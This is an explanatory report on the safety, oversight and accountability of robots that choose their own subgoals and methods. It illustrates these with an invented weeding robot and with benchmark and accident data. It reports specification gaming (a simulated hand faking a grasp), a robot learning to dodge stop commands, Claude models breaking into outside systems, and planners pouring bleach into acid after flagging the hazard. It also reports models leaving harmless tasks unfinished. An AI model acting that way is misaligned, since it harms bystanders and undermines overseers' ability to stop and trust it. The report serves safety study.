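# Robots That Choose Their Own Subgoals and Methods: Safety, Oversight and Accountability

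## What these robots decide and what people still decide

An autonomous robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own actions. People give some autonomous robots a task and let them choose the subgoals (intermediate results on the way to the task) and the method (the sequence of actions by which the robot tries to reach each subgoal). Engineers build robots like this for places where nobody can write out every step beforehand, such as hospital wards, where conditions change from hour to hour, and farms, where weeds differ from field to field.

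The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the robot to use, has to approve it without a complete list of what it will do. The supervisor who watches it at work and anyone who investigates an accident must also do their jobs without such a list. All of them first need to know which choices the robot makes and which ones people still make.

An automated machine makes none of these choices. It follows steps or rules that its designers fixed in advance. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an underground train that runs without a driver but has no autonomy. The train may respond differently to different inputs, but it never deviates from its rules and does not learn.

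### Three levels of choice

From here on, this report uses one invented example. A grower puts a wheeled robot on a ten-hectare vegetable field and tells it to keep the field free of weeds. The robot has cameras, a mechanical hoe and an arm with a gripper. An automated version of this machine would drive fixed lines between the rows with its hoe down, whether or not there were weeds. How much an autonomous version decides for itself depends on its level of autonomy, and van Lier and colleagues distinguish three levels.

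At the lowest level, people set the goal and the robot chooses only the method. The standard case is reinforcement learning, in which a developer defines a numerical reward and the robot learns, over many trials, to make it as large as possible. The weeding robot might earn one point for each weed it pulls and lose ten for each lettuce it damages. It might then learn how fast it can drive before the hoe starts clipping lettuces.

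A robot at the middle level also divides up the task. Keeping ten hectares free of weeds is too much to attempt in one go, so the robot sets itself smaller tasks, builds the skills for them and combines those skills. Designers still supply the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guide this division, but a heuristic leaves far more open than a rule such as "Hoe row 1, then row 2", which specifies the robot's actions. The heuristic "Do first whatever makes the rest easier" specifies only how to choose them, so nobody can predict from it which subgoals the robot will set in a field it has never seen.

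The highest level is open-ended learning, in which the robot's only assignment is to learn as much as it can about acting in its environment, and it keeps finding new goals and skills on its own. Van Lier and colleagues admit that this is far from what robotics mostly needs, since developers usually build a robot for a specific job. They still expect the techniques to be useful in working machines, because a robot that has learned broadly can cope better when its instructions are vague or its surroundings change.

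People set the final goals at all three levels, even for the open-ended learner. Van Lier and colleagues write that only humans can set final goals, unless a robot has "full autonomy", which they leave out of their discussion. They do mention the remote possibility that a robot might override the objectives people gave it. People also set the purpose, which is what they want the robot to achieve or avoid in any place or situation. The purpose narrows the range of settings in which the robot works but does not determine what it will learn there.

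### Two routes to a new goal

A robot may need new goals even when it is following a person's instruction. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, a discussion of household and service robots, describe two ways a robot could come to have new goals. In one, the owner gives an instruction that calls for new behaviour. For example, a household robot designed for indoor work is told to fetch cash from a machine at the bank. It now needs goals it never had before: crossing the roads, getting through the crowd, queuing, operating the machine and bringing the money home. In the other, the robot takes the initiative, as when it recognises that a visitor is hungry and bakes a cake.

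The cake is a partial exception to the statement that final goals come from people. In the design that Rolf and Crook propose, the robot assigns an expected value to possible states of the world, predicts which would be the most valuable and takes that state as its goal. It evaluates an instructed goal in the same way, with obedience as one of the factors. Designers choose the factors at the outset, such as self-preservation or social acceptance, and the people around the robot shape the social ones through their reactions. People therefore influence the goal indirectly, and there is no instruction to check the cake against. Rolf and Crook are writing about future machines and say explicitly that they are not arguing for building them.

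The weeding robot would be on the instruction route if the grower told it to get the field ready for Saturday's visitors, a job that involves more than weeding. It would be on the initiative route if it finished early and began picking slugs off the lettuces because the grower had reacted well to healthy plants before.

### How a subgoal arises

The oldest of the three mechanisms in use is the symbolic planner, a program that searches for a chain of actions leading to a stated goal. Rolf and Crook cite STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Engineers describe the world in statements that are either true or false, and they list each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). The program works back from the goal by finding an action whose effects include the goal and turning each unmet precondition into a subgoal. It repeats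 this for each subgoal until it reaches statements that are already true, and the actions it has found, in reverse order, form the plan.

Suppose the weeding robot's goal is "bed 14 has no weeds". It can achieve this by hoeing, but only if the soil is dry, its battery is above 30 per cent and it is at bed 14. The soil is dry, but the battery is at 12 per cent, so "battery above 30 per cent" becomes a subgoal. The robot must be at its dock to charge, so getting there becomes a further subgoal. The robot therefore drives to its dock first.

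Rolf and Crook are roughly right, for a symbolic planner, that subgoals of this sort must stay within the limits of the design because designers wrote the goal they come from. Such a program can combine subgoals in an order nobody expected, but it cannot produce one for which no engineer wrote a statement. The claim does not hold for every robot that divides up a task. In Rolf and Crook's own example of an errand to the bank, the owner states the goal, and the subgoals take the robot out of the only environment its designers had in mind.

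A robot with intrinsic motivation can start learning without a stated goal. An internal learning signal, such as novelty, surprise or growing skill, drives its exploration. The robot acts, computes the signal from what happened and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. It next targets situations that produce a strong signal, and it keeps the skills it learns along the way.

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, sorts these signals into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent senses into what it does. The researchers trained 20 policies in simulated arenas with three odour sources and 12 to 50 obstacles. Each policy learned over 50 million decisions, and the intrinsic signal was its only reward.

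The method that best accounted for both the behaviour and the neural activity under study goes by the name DIAYN. It gives the agent a skill label Z at random and rewards the agent for visiting states S from which an onlooker could guess the label. The core of the quantity it maximises is

H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where H measures uncertainty. With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is 3 bits. If all eight skills lead to the same places, seeing the state does not help the onlooker, H(Z | S) is also 3 bits and the score is 0. If each skill leads somewhere of its own, the onlooker's uncertainty falls to 0 and the score is 3. The agent ends up with eight clearly different things it can do, and no person chose what they would be.

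People can narrow a robot's freedom to choose its own goals a good deal. The very small robot in *tinyDSM* (2026) generates its own goals, but it selects them from a graph of skills that people drew up beforehand. It weighs how fast it is improving at a skill against how difficult the skill is, and the design keeps it from permanently neglecting any skill. Empowerment, the subject of the University of Hertfordshire's *Herts researchers take a step closer to developing robots* (2024), is a looser drive. It favours actions that widen the range of outcomes open to the robot later, and it can fully replace an external reward. Most earlier studies of empowerment relied on simulation.

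In the vegetable field, a robot rewarded for improving its skills might choose to practise holding the hoe two centimetres deep in wet clay, turning at the end of a row without touching a plant, or lifting a dandelion with its root whole. It might also practise pushing stones along a furrow, since it is rewarded for improvement at that too. It would stop practising this only when someone ties its learning to the weeding task. If the same robot were rewarded for empowerment instead, it would tend to keep its battery full and wait where the tracks cross, because it can reach more of the field from there.

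Much of the progress of 2026 concerns a third mechanism, which joins two neural networks. A language-model planner is a large language model that turns an instruction into a list of steps for a robot. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Together they run in a loop:

1. The planner receives the task and pictures of the scene, and writes a list of steps in words.
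2. It passes one step to the vision-language-action model, which moves the wheels, arm and gripper.
3. It checks new pictures to see whether the step has succeeded.
4. It passes on the next step, repeats the last one or rewrites the list.

The third step is harder than it looks. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that switches between tasks, verifies success and suggests corrections. On a test of finding the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the planner was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. A hoe moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time.

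A language model can send commands to a robot itself, but one reason to use two networks is speed. *Robot-Use Agents* notes the long delay between commands while the language model computes its answer and sends it over the internet. Researchers at Anthropic found another reason in 2026. The language models they tested mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but the same kind of model could complete real navigation and handling tasks when it supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

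Given the grower's instruction, the planner might produce this plan: photograph every bed; start where the weeds are about to set seed; move the irrigation hose off bed 6; hoe between the rows; use the gripper on weeds close to a stem; look again in five days. The grower never mentioned a hose, and no engineer wrote an action for moving one, which a symbolic planner would have needed. The language model generated that step from what it had learned from text about gardens and from a picture showing a hose across the bed.

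### What such robots can do in late 2026

Most robots at work today don't choose their own subgoals or methods. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids are a small but fast-growing group, with about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and around 82,000 projected for 2026. Rachman and colleagues call the more versatile machines "glitchy".

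*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how glitchy such control is, using a test run entirely in simulation. Each language model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model first had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files. The criteria for success were physical. In the plant-watering task, for example, every pot had to receive at least 60 millilitres and no more than 20 per cent of the water could be spilled.

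The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Results varied widely by task. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. Yet across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A grower could not have predicted the laundry failures from the abacus results, and has no better reason to assume that a robot that hoes well can also move a hose.

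The other prominent result comes from real factories. On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that, in an accompanying trial, Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96 per cent. A planner model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

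That is one failure in 25 on a single well-defined job, and the partners call the trial a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts matters because with 48 successes in 50, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 87 and 99 per cent, while 960 in 1,000 would narrow that range to roughly 95 to 97 per cent.

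These figures will probably soon be out of date. The previous model in the series, Gemini Robotics 2, came out only in July and was slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks by Google DeepMind's own numbers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and to 43 per cent in the next three months. General language models now hold the first two places in the company's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

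### Remote human operators

Some robot work that looks independent relies on human direction, most commonly during training. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains how robots learned to insert a key or spread peanut butter. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The robot can then do the task without the operator, using a method that is largely the operator's.

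When a person steers a robot live, that person makes choices that onlookers credit to the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, staff remotely controlled part of what the company's Optimus humanoids did among the guests. A year later, the company 1X opened orders for its household humanoid NEO and offered remote sessions in which an employee would guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Self-driving taxis use a lighter form of remote control, in which staff help a car that cannot resolve a situation. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the taxi company Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received such help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

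No dependable figure shows how much robots as a whole decide for themselves in late 2026, and the amount varies from one machine to the next. In the Artificial Analysis test, the language model controlled the robot. Reports of the Mercedes-Benz trial describe the sorting as autonomous, but a success rate alone does not show how often a person intervened. A grower who watches a video of a robot clearing a bed of thistles therefore also needs the record of operator interventions. If a person was steering, the robot on sale may not be able to repeat the work without an operator.

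## How self-chosen subgoals and methods cause harm

The subgoals and methods a robot chooses can cause harm even when no part has failed and nobody has misused the robot. This happens in six main ways. One accident can involve several of them, but a deployer needs to know them separately because their warning signs differ.

### Six mechanisms

Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure of success while failing to do what people wanted. It arises because designers have to turn what they want into something the robot can count. If the weeding robot earns one point per weed, it scores once for a dandelion it lifts with the whole root. A dandelion it snaps off at the surface grows back in about two weeks, so the same plant is worth five points over a ten-week season. A robot that learns from its score will learn to snap dandelions. The warning sign is a score that keeps improving while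 an independent check, such as a hand count of weeds in a few square metres, does not. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

A side effect is a change the robot causes that its goal neither requires nor rules out. Side effects occur because an instruction mentions only a few of the things the robot can affect. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord can pull the pitcher to the floor, but a collision check would miss this because the arm never touches the pitcher. In the vegetable field, the planner's step of moving the hose off bed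 6 would dry out the seedlings in bed 7 over the next few days if the hose also waters that bed. The early signs of side effects are objects that have moved for no reason the grower can think of and complaints from people not involved in the weeding. Photographs of the whole area before and after a job will show more side effects than the robot's list of completed steps.

Some subgoals, such as keeping power or access, are useful for almost any task. A robot can pull more weeds if its battery is full, the gates are open and nobody switches it off. The reward for pulling weeds can be enough to make it avoid being stopped, even if it has no fear of being switched off. Suppose it pulls 400 weeds an hour, and the grower stops it by remote control for an hour each afternoon while children walk home along the track. If the remote does not reach the far corner of the field, a robot that happens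 to be there during that hour is rewarded for 400 more weeds, and it may learn to do its afternoon work in that corner. It might also prop open a gate that used to delay it, or stay on a charging dock that another machine needs. A grower should take notice if the robot holds on to things between jobs, seeks access that weeding does not require, or misses more stop commands than it used to. The nearest evidence from real systems involves software rather than robots. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

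A robot that learns by trial and error will also do some damage while exploring. It cannot learn how deep to hoe beside a lettuce without sometimes going too deep, and the ten-point penalty comes only after the lettuce is destroyed. Tsai and colleagues point out that the physical world has no simple reset. Intrinsic motivation extends the risk beyond the assigned task. For example, a robot that has practised on stones in a furrow may go on to practise on the irrigation pipes. The signs of such exploration are repeated actions with no visible purpose, and damage that clusters in the first days on a new site or after a software update.

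In the fifth mechanism, a robot competently pursues the wrong goal after conditions change. When two goals call for the same behaviour during training, the results do not show which one the robot has learned. If the weeding robot trained in spring, when every green plant between the rows was a weed, "remove weeds" and "remove anything green between the rows" would have earned identical scores. In July the grower sows clover between the rows to feed the soil, and the robot hoes out all of it. Better scoring in spring would not have prevented this, because the spring scores were already accurate.

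In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced this failure by training an agent on video game levels where the coin always lay at the far end. The agent learned to run to the end, and when they moved the coin, it ran past it. Rolf and Crook imagine a household robot sent to the bank for cash. If the robot is used to taking any object its owner wants, it might steal the cash when it cannot withdraw it. Error messages are little help in catching this failure because the robot works smoothly throughout. The main warning sign is a robot that acts confidently but gets bad results soon after a change of season, site or layout.

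Finally, steps that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. This usually happens when a safety check covers only one action and the present scene, and leaves out what earlier actions left behind. For example, the weeding robot drops its weeds on the nearest bare ground, which is beside its charging dock. When it comes back to charge five days later, the weeds are dry, and heat from the charger could set them on fire.

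Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth. Someone interrupts it while rinsing the cloth, and it later uses the same cloth on a light-coloured chair. An entry reading "cleaned" in the task record would not show whether the paint had come out. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a robot abandons a task while holding a full container. Supervisors should look for half-finished jobs and for records that list a task as done when it was only attempted.

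### Tests of hazardous plans

Experiments on language-model planners mostly concern side effects and unsafe sequences. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) is one of the best-known studies, though the models it first tested for discrimination, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, are now old. The prompts covered ordinary robot decisions and changed only the description of the person, so that the probabilities the models gave to each option could be compared. GPT-3.5 almost always preferred to ask a non-disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the other person's disability. Mistral 7B chose an expression of disgust for a robot meeting a Christian, Muslim or Jewish person.

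They then asked four chatbots available in December 2023 whether each of 31 harmful tasks was acceptable. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. All four rejected "sexual predation" when the prompt used those words, but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. This matters because a planner works with descriptions of steps, which may not name the harm the steps add up to.

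The chatbots only rated tasks in text, once per condition, and did not control a robot. The study also counts a model as unsafe after a single failure, a standard it takes from aircraft testing. When King's College London announced the journal version in *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), it called such robots "currently unsafe", although the chatbots were by then almost two years old.

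In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models produce safe plans for robots. They built 12,279 tasks in which some actions cause harm only in certain circumstances. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near, but putting it in a drawer is not. The model receives a description of the circumstances but no list of dangers, and a program checks its plan against fixed rules. The researchers ran 23 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of them, but about 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous.

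The results fit a simple formula closely:

S ≈ F × SI

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters produced workable plans for 0.5 per cent of tasks, and one with 405 billion did so for 52.5 per cent. The share of tasks on which the model avoided danger, whether or not its plan worked, rose only from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of how often a plan was both workable and safe, which was 0.2 per cent of tasks for the small model and 27 per cent for the large one. By the same method, plans that worked but were dangerous rose from 0.3 to 25 per cent of tasks. A planner too weak to finish a task is also too weak to do much harm, so a deployer who replaces it with a better one should expect more workable plans that are dangerous as well as more that are safe. Models also did worse on safety when the safe plan needed extra actions, such as opening a drawer first.

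Judging whether a single action is safe is easier than keeping a long plan safe. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 single actions to judge and 243 household tasks to plan, in scenes with an average of 12 possible hazards. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8 per cent of the unsafe single actions, but only about half of its plans were free of hazards. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 78 per cent of its plans both successful and safe after the researchers asked it to look for hazards and revise. Without safety examples, guidelines or that revision step, 36 per cent of its plans were both successful and safe.

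Small, separate lapses could explain much of this gap, so it does not prove that the models overlook dangerous combinations. A model that catches each hazard 92 per cent of the time would catch all twelve only about 36 per cent of the time. Most of the plans that were still unsafe after Gemini revised them failed at the end, by leaving something such as a burner on or a cupboard open.

Both of these studies used only text. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) put six newer models in charge of a simulated robot arm. Each of the eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks paired an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene, and Alt ran every task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to direct control of the arm. The experiment had 11,480 episodes, including harmless versions of the tasks. On the hazardous versions, the models chose the unsafe action in 14 per cent of chat episodes and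 47 per cent of episodes with the arm.

The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11 to 31 per cent with no trend. These are the scores to compare with those of the 2023 chatbots, though only roughly, because the tasks differ. If a deployer buys a robot with an open-weight planner, the model's good answers in chat are little evidence that the robot will behave safely.

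In 73 per cent of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted. One task was to make up a solution from two stock bottles, which turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. These release chlorine gas when mixed. DeepSeek called this "a genuine hazard worth flagging", but poured anyway and did not give the warning until its final report. When a model refused, a scripted operator urged it to continue, and most of the models that gave in did so after the first reassurance. The two GPT models never gave in across 1,131 such episodes. But they were also cautious on harmless tasks with the arm and left 20 and 28 per cent of them unfinished, in some cases because a movement of the simulated arm had failed.

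Many of the failures Alt reports are failures to refuse, because the main version of each task had no safe way to comply. A second version of ten tasks added a safe route to the same result, which is closer to a robot choosing its own method. Unsafe actions in the settings with continuous control then fell from 40 to 25 per cent, but the models took the safe route in only 29 per cent of those episodes, compared with 55 per cent when they had to give a single answer. Alt covers only eleven tasks on one simulated arm and treats the differences between individual models as hypotheses.

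### Accident records

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. By contrast, most of these deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial machines, and 34 involved robots fixed in one place. In 32 cases the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that federal or state investigators examined, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

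Even the total is uncertain. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. Both counts come from researchers at the same federal agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

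Injuries are far more common than deaths, and most are minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 per cent of which involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. It also cites 77 severe incidents in federal reports from 2015 to 2022.

None of these figures measures how often a robot's own choice of goal or method caused the harm. Layne recorded the type of robot, whether it was mobile, whether it struck the person and whether maintenance was under way. Suresh and colleagues recorded mobility, collaboration with people, caging and power. They put "autonomous" and "automatic" robots into a single category, which included a guided vehicle that ran over a worker's hand. Neither scheme records the robot's goal, so neither could have identified a harmful subgoal. *Robot-related injuries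 in the workplace*, a study of federal severe-injury reports, calls for more structured and detailed accounts. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that a standard classification of robot injuries would make cases easier to find.

### Whether goal-setting is a separate cause

A sceptic can fairly say that robots hurt people for ordinary reasons, such as an unexpected restart, a missing guard, or someone entering the cell with the power on. The remedies are familiar too. For traditional robots, Layne advises respecting the guarded area and, for non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking it off. The trends also support this view. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while robot-related deaths in the United States stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Ohio's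 yearly claims fell by half between 2001 and 2020.

These records cannot show how dangerous it is for robots to choose their own subgoals, however, because hardly any robots did so at the time. Layne's data end in 2017 and Ohio's in 2020, before researchers began using large language models as robot planners. Even now, so few robots at work set their own subgoals that one would expect almost no recorded cases even if the danger were large.

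The sceptic is partly right about goal-setting robots as well. If a symbolic planner chooses a dangerous subgoal, the cause is often a precondition or effect that an engineer left out, which is a design fault much like a missing guard. The language-model results are harder to explain this way. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Farag and colleagues, no part could break, nobody gave a malicious order and a safe plan existed. Even so, between 19 and 52 per cent of the workable plans from each of the five most capable planners that Zhang and colleagues tested were dangerous.

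A fence can often protect people from a moving arm, whatever set the arm in motion. But it can't contain chlorine gas, secure a pitcher on the end of a cord or water seedlings, and a robot that shares a field or a kitchen with people has no fence. Choosing subgoals and methods is therefore a separate cause of dangerous plans, at least in simulation, though how many injuries it adds in practice is unknown.

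An ordinary accident and a bad plan can also combine to cause an injury. Suppose a stone jams the weeding robot's hoe and the grower reaches in to free it. Because bed 9 is unfinished, the planner repeats the weeding step, and the hoe injures the grower. Investigators would probably attribute the injury to maintenance, since locking off the power first would have prevented it whatever the robot had planned. That would be correct but incomplete, because the decision to repeat the step also contributed.

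## Stating the purpose and enforcing limits

When the planner restarted the hoe beside the grower's hand, it was following an instruction to keep the field free of weeds, with no mention of hands. People can state the purpose more fully, so that the goals the robot sets itself come closer to what they want. They can also enforce limits that apply whatever the robot plans. A deployer needs both, because a robot can misread a carefully stated purpose, and a limit stops only the actions that somebody thought to rule out.

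### From a purpose to a goal in one kitchen

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, distinguish three levels. The first is a person's purpose, such as having fruit sorted into different containers, which stays the same wherever the robot works. The second is the robot's internal version of that purpose. This is a "need" if the designer built it in, as with keeping the battery charged, and a "mission" if the robot acquired it while working, for example from a user's instruction. The third and lowest level consists of goals, the states of a particular place that would satisfy the purpose. In one kitchen the goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

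Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment at the level of goals. For any one place, let

H = the states that the person, on seeing them, would accept as achieving the purpose

R = the states that the robot, from its sensors, would accept as achieving its mission

The robot is aligned with the person in that place when H = R.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen with the apples and pears mistakes green pears for apples in its camera images. A pot of six apples and one green pear is in R but not in H, so the robot stops and records a success that the person would reject. If the robot instead accepts only containers with sides, pears on a plate are in H but not in R, so it looks for a bowl and may open cupboards that the owner wanted left shut. In the kitchen with the bananas and pineapples, neither fault would show and the same robot would be fully aligned, so a good demonstration in one kitchen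 is weak evidence of how the robot will behave in another.

The latest version of the framework divides the task of reconciling autonomy with alignment into four sub-problems: human-robot alignment, grounding, competence and arbitration.

Human-robot alignment means giving the robot its purpose. A designer can build the purpose in, but only if they foresee it. A user can state it in words, but the robot must then interpret words such as "container". The robot can also infer the purpose from examples that the user approves, but this takes the user's time, and a few examples may support the wrong conclusion. If the yellow fruit went on the left in all three approved kitchens, the robot may have learned a rule about left and right rather than the user's purpose.

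Grounding turns the general purpose into a specific goal for the robot's current surroundings. To sort fruit, for example, the robot has to work out which objects are fruit and which are containers, and then come up with arrangements that would count as sorted. It could fail on objects that are hard to classify, such as a tomato, which may or may not count as fruit, or a sink, which may or may not count as a container.

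Competence is the robot's ability to reach a goal once it has one. How much competence it needs depends on what the user wants. With two kinds of fruit and four containers, there are twelve ways to give each kind its own container. A user who wants the fruit sorted needs only one of them, and the robot can pick the one it does best. Another user may want the robot to be ready for any arrangement requested later. For that case, Baldassarre and colleagues average the robot's competence over all the states that satisfy the purpose, so a robot that always achieves three of the twelve arrangements and never the other nine scores 0.25.

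Arbitration is the choice between purposes that compete. Where the purposes are compatible, Baldassarre and colleagues add up their utilities, each multiplied by a priority:

U = π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + …

Here u measures how desirable a state is for one purpose, and π measures how much that purpose matters compared with the others. Their example is an imagined robot with a mission to visit a person in the daytime, at priority 10, and a need to keep its battery charged, at priority 2. It keeps visiting until it risks a flat battery, and at night it sometimes passes close to the sleeping person. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives a negative utility to approaching people at night. Suppose a visit is worth 0.3 and charging a low battery is worth 0.8. Under the old priorities, visiting scores 3 and charging scores 1.6, so the robot visits. Lowering the mission's priority reduces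 the score for visiting to 1.5, so the robot charges instead.

The user in this story learns what to correct by watching the robot make mistakes. That is tolerable when a mistake only drains the battery, but nobody should have to learn this way that the hoe must stay off when a hand is near.

### Focusing what a robot learns

A robot that learns by exploring needs some direction even before it has a task, or it may spend its time on useless activities such as pushing stones along a furrow. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested whether a spoken purpose can supply that direction. They simulated a robot arm on a table with three cubes (red, green and blue) and two boxes. The user's purpose was for the robot to learn to manipulate either blue or green objects. Software turned the speech into text, an object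 detector listed what was on the table, and a language model picked out the relevant objects.

The arm then started practising near a relevant cube. Its reward gave equal weight to novelty, bringing the gripper within 15 centimetres of the cube, and lifting the cube by at least 5 centimetres. Novelty was measured by how much several internal models differed in their predictions of what would happen next.

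Cartoni and colleagues tested their robot on 24 goals, each given as a picture: six arm postures, two reaches, eight pushes and eight pick-and-place tasks. They compared it with LEXA, the exploration method they had built on, and with their own version of ALAN, which rewards a robot for changing its surroundings. The robot with a purpose did clearly better on goals involving the cube it had practised with. It learned to put that cube in a box, a task on which the other two made no progress. It did somewhat worse on tasks with the other cube, and all three methods did about equally well on the postures.

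These averages come from three training runs per condition, or nine for LEXA, in a very simple simulated world. Part of the advantage follows from the design, since rewarding a robot for lifting a cube also helps it learn to place one. But Cartoni and colleagues gave no reward for pushing cubes or using the boxes, so the robot learned more than the added rewards covered.

A purpose of this kind makes a robot more likely to learn some things but does not rule anything out. The arm's reward does not discourage it from knocking the red cube off the table. If the grower told the weeding robot to learn about weeds, it would probably spend less time on the irrigation pipes, but it could still practise on them.

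### Ranks, penalties and people's options

The simplest way to rule out an outcome is to specify it, which people can do in the purpose framework by giving it a negative utility that makes the robot avoid it. With weighted priorities, however, a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the negative utility. If crossing the public footpath loses the weeding robot 50 points and there are 60 weeds worth one point each on the other side, it will cross. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a strict ranking as the alternative, in which the robot must satisfy its safety purposes before it considers any others. If staying off the footpath were a safety purpose, no number of weeds would justify crossing it.

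The best-known ranking is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a story published in 1942. A robot must not hurt people or let them come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Salge and Polani (2017) explain in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* why engineers cannot simply build these laws into a robot. A robot perceives the world very differently from a person and has no easy way to connect the word "harm" with its sensor readings. Understanding English perfectly would not solve this, because people themselves argue in court about what counts as harm. In several of Asimov's own stories, robots find loopholes in the laws.

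A strict ranking that puts zero risk above everything else would also keep a robot in its dock, because almost every movement carries some risk to somebody. People therefore have to set a level of residual risk below which the robot can consider lower-ranked priorities. Setting that level requires weighing harms against benefits, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ranks and negative utilities both depend on someone naming the bad outcome beforehand. A side-effect penalty covers changes that nobody named. In its general form, the robot maximises

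R − β × D(s, s₀)

where R is the reward for the task, s is the state of the surroundings after the robot has acted, s₀ is a baseline state, D measures the difference between the two, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. Suppose that clearing bed 6 is worth 40 points and means moving the hose three metres. If β is 5 points per metre, the penalty is 15 and the robot moves the hose. If β is 20, the penalty is 60 and the robot leaves the hose and the weeds where they are.

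The effect of the limit depends heavily on how D is defined. Moving a hose three metres is a small change, but it can kill the seedlings in bed 7. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. Moving the hose would then carry a small penalty because someone can put it back, while killing a seedling would carry a larger one because nobody can revive it. The robot would still have to predict that moving the hose will kill the seedling.

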